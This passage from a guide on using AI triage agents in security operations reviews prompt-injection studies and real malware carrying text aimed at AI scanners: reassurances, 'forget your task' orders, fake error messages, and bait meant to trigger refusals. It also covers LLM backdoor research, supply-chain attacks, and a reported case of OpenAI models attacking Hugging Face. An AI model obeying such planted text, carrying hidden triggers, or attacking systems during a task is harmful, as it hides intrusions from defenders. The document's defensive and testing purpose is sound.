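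Summaries, which are what managers read, were the weakest point. With no defence in place, context manipulation spoiled 96 per cent of them. By the researchers' count, none of the spoiled summaries carried an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that searched for that label would have missed them all. However, the one spoiled summary they print does call the traffic benign, so their count may be too low.

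Forcing the model to choose from fixed labels raised the success rate of persona hijacks to 33 per cent, compared with 15 per cent with tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has fewer options, the false claim of authority leads it to choose "harmless" more often, but they did not test this. Their margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so this difference is probably real, but the difference between 15 and 22 per cent could be due to chance.

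The experiment did not include a run of the same entries without added text. The failed overrides partly make up for this, because the model labelled none of those 120 attacks harmless and so could evidently recognise them. But a strange command in a log may itself look suspicious, so the model might have missed more attacks in entries without one.

The researchers also built a simulated analyst from older published results. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92 per cent of the time in undefended classification, but none succeeded against the real model. Success rates for one model are evidently a poor guide to those for another, and the real model here was gpt-4o-mini, a small one that OpenAI released in 2024.

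### Results on newer models

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a customer's script that the company's researchers found in March, padded with thousands of lines, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. The researchers then scattered similar notices through 100 scripts they already knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 requests in all. The report does not name the models, but it classes three as "frontier", meaning a developer's most capable.

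With 20 reassuring notices in each script, none of the three frontier models did worse than without them. One small model's detection rate fell from 90 per cent to 67, and another's from 72 to 67. The first had been the best detector of the seven models, so a security operations centre that chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked the one easiest to fool. With 1,000 notices, all three frontier models caught more scripts than they had with none, apparently because so much reassurance looks like fraud.

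Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from 67.3 to 53.3 per cent when notices made up less than 1 per cent of a file. That comparison is misleading because a few short notices make up so little of a file only when the file is large, and the models did badly on large files anyway. Without any notices, they caught 94 per cent of scripts under 100 kilobytes and 18 per cent of those over 3 megabytes. When Cloudflare's five size groups are weighted by the number of scripts in each, the average detection rate across all seven models is 66.8 per cent without notices and 66.9 per cent for the same scripts with 20. Burying the malicious lines in a large amount of ordinary library code reduced detection far more than any assurance did.

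A stronger model isn't a dependable defence, though. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on language models that were grading translations, code and maths answers. Models built for longer reasoning showed no consistent advantage. The study didn't use security logs, but the graders were in much the same position as a triage agent, because the party being assessed had written the text they were reading.

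### Text for AI analysts in real malware

Malware authors were fooling machine-learning detectors before language models came into use. A conventional classifier computes a score from measurements of a file, and an attacker changes the file until the score looks harmless. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber got known malware past a Cylance product by adding harmless material from a computer game to the files. The added material shifted the score but contained no instructions to the classifier.

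Attackers and testers now automate this search. Mott (2025) reports that a model trained by the security firm Outflank produced malware that fully evaded Microsoft's endpoint product about 8 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a malware lab that used AI agents to develop and test evasion techniques. A team can test for this kind of evasion by altering malicious programs and watching how the detection score changes. Prompt injection needs a separate test because it works through the meaning of the text the AI reads.

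In one early case, a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, contained a sentence assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads and found the package still available nearly two years after its upload in February 2024. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, had listed it since 20 February 2024, and the security firm Koi says its own engine flagged the attempt at manipulation. The package stayed available because nobody removed it after it was detected, not because of the sentence aimed at AI scanners.

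Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished piece of malware containing instructions for any AI reading it to forget its task and report that it had found nothing. Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis.

Other attackers try to stop the analysis, rather than change its result, by setting off the kind of safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July. The security company ESET found a script from the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 that contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) explains that the group hoped an AI scanner would react to the comment and never examine the rest of the script, which installs more malware. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes the same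 trick in a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages.

Attackers have varied this approach. A backdoor for Apple computers, which SentinelLabs links to North Korea, contained 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and similar faults, meant to make an AI agent give up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*. Another npm package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times to reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

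Most of these reports show what the attackers intended but not whether they succeeded. Cisco's research group Talos measured the effect, and *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) puts the success rate of the best techniques at about 35 per cent of test runs. Talos has collected 84 samples from four malware families that carry such text. One comment describing the script as merely a prime number generator has appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

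A scanner can search for known wordings of an attacker's text, and a match is good evidence of malice. But the search will miss some new wordings, because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in many ways. This weakens Fetterman's argument that the text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for the model to read it.

### Defences and what they cost

Labelled tags are the easiest defence to add, since they need only a change to the prompt. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, the tags cut persona hijacks in classification from 68 to 15 per cent but left context manipulation in summaries at 75 per cent. They are worth having, but a SOC shouldn't rely on them alone.

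Removing the attacker's text is more thorough. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code before a model reads it, which loses little because comments don't affect what a program does. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attackers who used planted telemetry to steer AI agents into compromising the systems they were running. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

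In many logs, though, the attacker's text is the evidence. A web address may contain the attack itself, and a list of attempted user names shows which accounts someone was trying to enter. A SOC can replace each distinct value with a code and keep the originals for its analysts. The model can then detect that 40 logins shared one device description without reading the description, but it can't recognise a malicious command, so this method suits login records better than web requests.

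Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off. The defence that stopped most attacks, which breaks the text into unusual fragments, also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Asking a language model whether the text contained an attack gave a better balance but required one extra request per item.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built such a screen for a SOC. Before the main model sees a log entry, a separate request checks whether the entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions of its own. Another request checks the main model's answer for private data. The screen raised the share of hostile entries recognised from 25.0 to 94.5 per cent and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. All the hostile entries were adapted from requests in public collections used to test whether models will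 produce harmful content. The results therefore show how well the screen recognises suspicious text, not how often that text would have changed a verdict.

The median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single computer. At that speed, a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day would need four such computers to handle about 79 hours of processing a day. Putting a smaller model in front to pass the easy cases cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but recognition fell to 58.0 per cent. A simple program that undoes common disguises, such as swapped letters and encoding, caught all 50 disguised entries without using a model, but it can't catch a hostile sentence in ordinary spelling.

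If the SOC drops the alerts that a screen blocks, an attacker can hide an alert by making it look hostile enough to block. Blocked alerts should go to a person, like any other alert without a verdict. In ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET similarly advises running further checks when an answer is missing and not relying on a single model alone to decide whether code is safe.

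Restricting the output to fixed choices keeps planted sentences out of reports, but the model can still pick the wrong choice, as the 33 per cent figure for persona hijacks shows. The restriction also removes the explanation that an analyst might use to notice the mistake.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on what the model is allowed to do. Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling an account. Separate software checks the details and writes the command. In a live trial with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. One had a target in the wrong format, which the software would have rejected. Four would have blocked an address when the right response was to disable an account. All 41 waited for a person's approval, and none was carried out during the trial.

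A short list of permitted actions doesn't prevent the AI from taking one against the wrong target. An attacker might get the Paris firm to block its own bank. *PocketAgents* (2026) adds a check that every target in the model's report appears in the telemetry the model was given. This catches invented addresses, but an attacker who can write to the telemetry can put the bank's address there. Closing an alert is also an action, so a triage agent that can't block or delete anything can still do serious harm if it can mark an intrusion as harmless without anyone checking.

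The remaining defence is to compare the model's verdict with a rule that never reads the attacker's text. The refusal tricks have no effect on such rules. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an analysis that makes the same point about pattern matching and behavioural rules. In the Paris firm, though, having a person review every disagreement between the model and the impossible-travel rule would bring back most of the 200 false alarms a day. The firm could instead use a narrower rule that fires when an impossible journey is followed within an hour by a new mail-forwarding setting that sends mail outside the company. If the model calls such a login harmless, an analyst reviews it regardless of the model's reasons. This adds a few reviews a day, and it covers only the attacks for which someone has written a rule.

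### A before-and-after test on paired logs

To test whether planted text changes its AI's verdicts, a team needs pairs of records that differ only in a field the attacker controls. For the Paris login, both records show the same account, the same two cities and times, a successful second factor and an ordinary device description. In one record, a test sentence follows the device description.

Direct orders alone would make the test too easy, so the test sentences should also include false claims of authority, imitated formatting, fake error messages and text meant to make the AI refuse its task, in more than one language. Someone other than the person who set up the defences should write them, and the vendor shouldn't see them beforehand. Where possible, the team should send them through a real web server or sign-in page on a test network, because logging software may shorten or alter a value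 before it reaches the model. The AI's ability to act on live systems must be turned off during the test.

Suppose the team stages 200 attacks and runs each pair through its triage agent. These figures are invented:

| Verdict on the original record | Altered record: "intrusion" | Altered record: "harmless" | Altered record: no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intrusion" | 144 | 34 | 6 | 184 |
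| "Harmless" | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 150 | 44 | 6 | 200 |

The agent missed 16 attacks (8 per cent) without the added text and 44 (22 per cent) with it. With the text, it missed 34 attacks that it had caught before and caught 6 that it had missed, so the net increase of 28 understates how many attacks the text hid. An attacker who adds the text has about an 18 per cent chance (34 in 184) of turning a correct verdict into a miss. The 6 records without a verdict are harmless if they go to a person, but if they expire in the queue, the misses rise to 50.

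To see whether chance could explain the result, the team looks only at the 40 records whose verdict switched between "intrusion" and "harmless", leaving out the 154 whose verdict stayed the same. If the text had no effect, about half of the 40 should switch in each direction, and a split as uneven as 34 to 6 would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

Two more runs help rule out other explanations. In the first, the team resubmits the original records and counts how many verdicts change, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. In the second, it adds to each record a neutral sentence as long as the hostile one. If the neutral sentence hides as many attacks, the model is reacting to the extra text rather than its meaning, and a better phrase filter won't help.

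The team should also put the same sentences into harmless records, because an attacker may want to cause false alarms, for example to use up the firm's cap of 20 automatic account locks an hour.

If none of 200 pairs changes from "intrusion" to "harmless", the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, which could be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of requests. The result also applies only to the sentences and model tested, so the team should repeat the test when the provider changes the model and add new tricks as researchers report them.

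When the test finds a weakness, the changed pairs show which field let the text through. The team can encode or remove that field and run all the pairs again, along with a set of ordinary records to measure how the change affects the agent's handling of normal data. If the change cuts hidden attacks from 34 to 4 but doubles the agent's false alarms, the firm has to decide whether its analysts can handle the extra alarms.

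## Checking that the AI tool itself has not been altered

An attacker who can change the AI tool doesn't need to plant text in the logs it reads. Adding one instruction to the tool's standing instructions, to treat logins from a certain address range as harmless, could hide the Singapore login every time. The Paris firm's triage agent depends on at least seven things that someone could change, and the firm can inspect only some of them itself.

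| What could change | Check that would reveal it | Who can perform the check |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Compare the file's fingerprint and signature with the publisher's | The customer, if the publisher provides them |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Compare fingerprints, or rerun old cases if the model is hosted | The customer for a model on its own machines; only the provider can fingerprint a hosted one |
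| Training data | Trace where the documents came from and search the finished model for hidden behaviour | The model's developer; outsiders can search an open-weight model |
| System instructions (text the model receives before every alert) | Compare with the last approved version | Whoever writes them, often the vendor |
| Detection rules | Review the history of changes and stage an attack that each rule should catch | The SOC |
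| Connected tools | Compare versions and fingerprints with an approved list | The SOC, or the vendor if it runs the tools |
| Credentials | Compare existing keys with an approved list and review their use | The SOC, using the cloud provider's records |

Altering one tool often lets attackers alter others. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to alter a security scanner, then used the scanner to steal more credentials and alter other software.

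### The compromise of Trivy

Trivy, a free program maintained by the company Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically in their *build pipeline*, the series of steps that tests, packages and publishes software. Trivy isn't an AI system, but an AI code reviewer would often run in the same place.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole an access token in late February from the project's automation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The company replaced its credentials on 1 March but left some old ones working. In The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026), Aqua's head of open source, Itay Shakury, says the replacement "wasn't atomic", meaning that the team didn't change everything at once, and the attackers may have seen the new tokens.

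On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also took over an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, and didn't need to publish a new version to do so. GitHub projects mark each version with a *tag*, a label that points to a particular state of the code, and an account with enough rights can point the tag to different code. The add-on had more than 70 tags, and the attackers moved all but one to their own code. A pipeline that had requested the same version for years would then have received malicious code on its next run.

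The altered script first collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers, then ran the genuine scanner, so users received the report they expected. The attackers had copied the author, date and description of each original change. But their copies lacked the originals' GitHub signatures, and some changes dated 2021 built on code from March 2026.

Pipelines that requested the add-on by its *commit hash* were safe from the moved tags. A commit hash is computed from the code and its history, so different code has a different hash. GitHub's "Immutable" badge gave no such protection. It appeared beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them.

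Aqua Security contained the first wave in about three hours, although some poisoned tags stayed available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers, who still had access, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software images. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026) reports that neither version had a matching release on GitHub. Comparing the two sites would therefore have exposed them. Aqua Security has found no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. It builds those products on separate systems and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a review.

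The attack reached LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call language models from many providers through one interface and that a triage agent could easily include. The company's founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their pipeline did not fix the version of Trivy it used and ran the scan where it could access the passwords for publishing releases. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious LiteLLM versions on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's main source code stayed clean, so a customer who read it would have found nothing wrong. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its components, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

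The security firm CloudSEK estimates that the LiteLLM attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, but cautions that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). In October, attackers again published malicious LiteLLM packages, this time using stolen GitHub login tokens both to submit and to approve them (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

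The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through a compromised version of Trivy, which the Commission had received through its normal updates. They obtained a key to its Amazon cloud account on 19 March and used it the same day to look for more secrets. They also created a new access key for an existing user, a change that comparing keys against an approved list could reveal. The Commission's security operations centre received its first alerts five days later. By then the attackers controlled an account behind the Commission's public websites, and they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of its web hosting service.

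### Why access makes the damage worse

The stolen key also carried management rights over other Commission accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers used those rights to reach those accounts, but a vulnerability scanner does not need a key with those rights.

Security tools need more access than most software. An attacker who takes one over gains its rights to read files and logs, stop programs or lock accounts, and the tool's activity looks normal to the other defences. An attacker who controlled the Paris firm's triage agent could read the log platform and close any alert about the intrusion.

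The danger of altered security tools predates AI products. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. The company had signed the updates as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed them, although the attackers exploited far fewer. More recently, according to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026), an attacker took over the update system of cPGuard, a security product for web hosting servers, and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 of them.

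Threat analysts at Google judge that attacks on a supplier's own code or update system remain rare. Most of the few they identified in 2025 and early 2026 were espionage against a small number of chosen targets. Malicious open-source packages are much more common, so attackers are probably more likely to get in through the open-source components in the Paris firm's tools.

The firm can limit the damage by giving the triage agent read-only access to the log platform and using a separate account with few rights to lock users out. LiteLLM is making a similar change by running its security scans apart from its release process and replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. A one-day wait would have avoided Trivy 0.69.4 and both March LiteLLM releases, but not the moved tags, because those appeared to be old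 versions.

### What fingerprints and signatures can prove

A file fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string computed from the whole contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter in the file changes the result completely. LiteLLM published fingerprints for its audited releases after the attack. The customer needs to get the fingerprint from a place the attacker doesn't control, since anyone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the fingerprint next to it.

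A *signature* shows who approved the file. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a private key, and customers check the signature with the matching public key. This check doesn't protect them if an attacker steals the private key or, as at SolarWinds, inserts malicious code before the publisher signs.

*Build provenance* is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a file. In the March LiteLLM releases, the packages were compromised even though the source was clean. An installer that required a record linking each package to the published source could have rejected them. But the record is only as reliable as the system that identifies the publisher. The npm registry lets a project publish directly from its GitHub repository without a stored password. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a flaw in this feature that let an attacker publish someone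 else's package by registering a repository name that its owner had abandoned. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable before GitHub, which owns npm, released fixes.

*Hardware attestation* is a way to check which software a running machine has loaded. A security chip or processor records fingerprints of the software as it loads, then signs the record with a key built into the hardware. A provider that designed its service for this could show customers that its server had loaded a particular model file. Customers would still need to know the correct fingerprint, and the record might not include changes made after loading.

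All four methods can show that a file is the expected one, but not that it behaves well. The file that caused the CrowdStrike outage, for example, was genuine. A model that learned something harmful in training would also pass these checks, because the harmful behaviour is part of the file that the developer fingerprinted and signed.

### Behaviour hidden in the training data

A *backdoor* in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual word. An attacker could try to create one by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training data. To use it against a SOC, the attacker would put the trigger in a field such as the device description of a login.

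In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random word fragments. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

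The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Success in these experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

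The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the backdoor.

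None of this shows that a security product on sale has a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested no such product, and they put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves. The models they trained from scratch learned only to write gibberish, which a SOC would soon notice, rather than to overlook attacks. Those models also did not go through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove the backdoor. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. The study still gives customers good reason to ask a provider how it screens that data.

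Later experiments used triggers that would be harder to notice in a log. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that misbehave when the user's location is Reykjavik, the network address is in a certain block, or the user writes in a certain language. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026.

Anyone who has the weights can search them for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary or depend on context.

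Khilar's method (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, 2026) finds part of the trigger phrase without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who knew the method could train a model to push the trigger out of first place in the method's overall ranking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases related to one model's trigger. None of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but they could be enough to make an investigator suspicious. A customer of a hosted model can't run any of these searches.

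### A private set of old cases

The customer can keep a private set of past cases with known answers and check whether the AI still gives the same verdicts. Software developers call this a *regression set*. The Paris firm might choose 300 cases, half real or staged attacks and half harmless, and remove any working passwords. The known answers should come from investigations that relied on evidence other than the AI's own verdicts.

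The team keeps the answers to the test cases from the vendor so that nobody can tune the product to them. The team can't hide the cases themselves from a hosted model, so it should send them through the same account and in the same format as ordinary alerts, without marking them as tests. It should also check that the provider won't train on the cases, replace some of them every few months, and hold another 100 in reserve for when it suspects a problem. As in the test with paired logs, the agent must not be able to act on live systems.

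To allow for the model's ordinary variation, the team first runs the set ten times and records the usual verdict on each case. Suppose about 3 of the 300 verdicts differ from the usual ones in a typical run. By chance alone, 8 or more would then differ in only about 1 run in 85. The team runs the set after every announced update, and at random times in between to catch unannounced changes. If that comes to about 100 runs a year, investigating whenever 8 or more verdicts differ would cause roughly one unnecessary investigation a year.

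An alteration that changed 5 per cent of verdicts would add about 15 differences and almost certainly cross the threshold, but one that changed 1 per cent would add about 3 and probably stay below it. The team therefore needs a stricter rule for clear attacks. If the AI detected an attack in all ten of the first runs and now classifies it as harmless, the team reruns that case five times and investigates if the wrong verdict persists.

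Investigators start by asking the vendor what changed and looking for something the affected cases have in common, such as a country or a type of device. Until they have an answer, people should review live alerts that resemble the affected cases. The set can't show whether sabotage or a legitimate update made the model worse, and some changed verdicts may be improvements.

The test would miss any trigger that appears in none of its cases. Suppose someone has altered the model to call every login from one block of 65,536 network addresses harmless. The most common address system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so 300 cases with random addresses would have about a 1 in 220 chance of including one from that block. Without one, the altered model could give its usual verdict on all 300 cases, however often the team ran them. A secret word would be even harder to include by chance, since there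 are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters. Cases that come close to the trigger may not help either, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested rarely responded to similar-looking triggers.

The team is more likely to find triggers made of ordinary values if it runs copies of its attack cases with different dates, cities, address ranges and languages. For example, old cases with their original dates would never set off the agent in *SilentCall*, but copies dated 2026 could. The Paris firm's narrow rule on impossible journeys and new forwarding settings doesn't depend on the model, so the firm still has that rule as a check against triggers nobody thinks to try.

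## Measuring how many attacks the AI misses

Rerunning old cases shows whether the AI's answers have changed, but not how many attacks it misses in ordinary use. That number is hard to get because analysts investigate the alerts the AI flags and seldom reopen the ones it closes.

### One day of alerts

The AI's *true positive rate*, or detection rate, is the share of real attacks that it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless alerts that it flags. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real attacks.

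Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day, and 10 of them come from 10 different real attacks. The AI has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| | AI flags it | AI closes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Of the 109 alerts the AI flags, 9 are real attacks, a precision of about 8 per cent. The AI flags only one harmless alert in a hundred, but there are 999 harmless alerts for every real attack, so false alarms far outnumber the attacks it catches. One attack is among the 9,891 closed alerts, where nobody will see it.

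Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of alerts that come from real attacks. The same AI would have a precision of 48 per cent if 100 of the 10,000 alerts came from real attacks, and under 1 per cent if only one did. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, its precision would be 99 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote the 99 per cent figure even though eleven out of twelve of the product's flags in this SOC would be wrong.

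Overall accuracy is no better a guide to missed attacks. The AI in the table classifies 99.0 per cent of alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert unread, and so missed every attack, would be right on 99.9 per cent.

The team can often set the AI to flag more events. If doing so raised the detection rate to 95 per cent and the false positive rate to 3 per cent, the team would catch one more attack every two days, but it would also have 200 more false alarms to review each day. At five minutes each, those would take nearly 17 hours. To judge whether the change is worthwhile, the team needs to know the detection rate, which it can't calculate from the AI's flags alone.

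### What a sample of closed alerts can show

The obvious check is to have analysts investigate a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose they review 300 and find no attacks. If 1 per cent of closed alerts were missed attacks, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that missed attacks make up no more than about 1 per cent of closed alerts.

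One per cent of 9,891 alerts is 99. The team doesn't know that only ten attacks took place that day, so as far as it can tell from the sample, the AI may have missed almost 100.

The sample also has only a 3 per cent chance (300 in 9,891) of containing the one attack that the AI missed. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, analysts would have to check 95 per cent of the closed alerts, or about 9,400, and the AI would then save them almost no work. If the AI missed one attack every day and the team reviewed 300 closed alerts every day, it would take 98 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. Each day's review would take 25 hours of analysts' time.

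Analysts can also be wrong. They may agree with the AI because they saw its verdict and reasons first, so the team should hide both until the analysts have recorded their own verdicts. And a sample of closed alerts cannot include attacks that never set off an alert.

Random sampling is still a good way to catch a large failure. If an update caused the AI to close so many real attacks that they made up 2 per cent of closed alerts, a random sample of 300 would almost certainly include one. The team can improve its odds of finding rarer misses by reviewing the kinds of alert where misses are most likely or would do most harm, such as those about administrators' accounts and new mail-forwarding rules. Suppose 200 of the day's closed alerts are of these kinds, and half of all misses occur among them. Reviewing those 200 gives a 50 per cent chance of finding the day's miss, compared with 2 per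 cent for 200 chosen at random. The team should also review a small random sample of the rest, in case it has guessed wrongly about where misses occur.

### Staging attacks without warning

In a *seeded test*, testers stage attacks on the organisation's own systems without warning the monitoring team, then count how many the team and its AI catch. Because the testers know about every staged attack, they can count the misses without having to search for unknown ones. They don't warn the team because analysts who expect a test read alerts more closely than usual. A staged attack also tests more than feeding the model an old case does, because catching it depends on the machines recording the activity, the rules raising an alert and someone responding.

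At the Paris firm, a tester could re-enact the Singapore login and the invoice-forwarding rule using a dummy clerk account, with the invoices sent to an address the firm controls. A controller outside the SOC knows the time, the account and the addresses, and can stop the test before responders wipe a server or call the police. The firm's management has to approve the test in writing, and some cloud providers also require notice.

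Suppose the firm stages 50 attacks and catches 45. Its best estimate of the detection rate is 90 per cent, but because the sample is small, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. A SOC that faces 10 real attacks a day would miss about 160 a year at the top of that range and about 780 at the bottom. If the firm staged 500 attacks and caught 450, the interval would narrow to between 87 and 92 per cent.

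These figures hold only for attacks like the staged ones. If all five misses came from the ten tests that used a mail-forwarding rule, the firm catches only about half of such attacks, a serious weakness that can't be seen in the 90 per cent average. The firm would learn little more from fifty copies of one attack than from a single copy, because the AI would probably treat them all alike. Real attackers will also use techniques in different proportions from the testers, and some will use techniques that the testers have never seen. The firm should report the results for each technique separately and add techniques from recent incidents to its tests.

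For every attack that gets through, the team should work out which step failed.

| What the records show afterwards | Step that failed |
|---|---|
| No trace of the attack | Telemetry |
| A trace, but no alert | Detection rules |
| An alert that the AI closed | AI triage |
| A flag that an analyst closed | Human review |
| A correct flag that reached nobody in time | Escalation |

This gives the firm two detection rates. If two of the five missed attacks never raised an alert and the AI closed the other three, the AI caught 45 of the 48 attacks it was shown, or 94 per cent. The SOC as a whole caught 45 of all 50, or 90 per cent. The AI's vendor will probably prefer the first rate, but the second is a better measure of how well the firm is protected.

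### Decoys, searches of old records and outside warnings

Real attacks can also reveal what the AI misses. To find them, the security team can plant *decoys*, such as fake passwords, files or machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Anyone who signs in with a fake password is almost certainly an intruder or a curious employee. The team can then check whether the AI flagged anything that person did beforehand. The decoy's alert should go straight to a person, because an AI that missed the earlier steps might dismiss the alert as well.

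AI attackers seem to fall for decoys more often than people do. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports research in which 21 AI models fell for them 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers. The research comes from Horizon3, which sells automated security testing. Its chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes the difference to the models' training on public cybersecurity data, which doesn't cover how a particular organisation sets up its network. He also warns that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy.

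Misses found through decoys are therefore not a fair sample. At Horizon3's rates, they would include AI attackers about twice as often as human ones, and would leave out the careful intruders that a SOC most needs to know about. Decoys placed only on inner systems would also fail to reveal attackers who got stuck on the outer ones. In a study by the security company Ensign InfoSecurity that the newspaper also describes, all ten AI models broke into a test system, but at least half had trouble stealing login details and moving between systems consistently.

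A *retrospective hunt* is a search of old records for attacks that nobody noticed at the time. Hunters can look for indicators of compromise published after an attack elsewhere, or for suspicious patterns. Kaspersky suggests several patterns in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, including a jump in login failures across several systems and an internal machine's credentials appearing on an outside one. A hunt can go back only as far as the records do, so deleting old telemetry also deletes evidence of missed attacks.

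Suppose hunters who ignore the AI's verdicts find 20 attacks from the past three months, and the AI had flagged 16 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 80 per cent, with an interval from 58 to 92 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because attacks that are easy for hunters to find are often easy for the AI to flag too. Hunters also miss things that are in the records. The plain search of Hugging Face's logs, for example, missed three-quarters of the secrets.

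Sometimes the first warning of an attack comes from a customer, the police or another company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI discovered that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. After an internal investigation that it had started on its own, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. It took this conversation to connect the two sides of the incident.

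A team should record every miss it learns of by any of these routes, along with the date of the first trace in its own records and the step that failed. The list sets only an upper limit on the detection rate. If the AI flagged 270 confirmed attacks in a month and the team learned of 8 misses, the AI caught at most 270 of 278 attacks, or about 97 per cent. In the SOC with 10 attacks a day and a true detection rate of 90 per cent, the AI would have missed another 22 attacks that month that nobody had found.

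### What benchmarks measure

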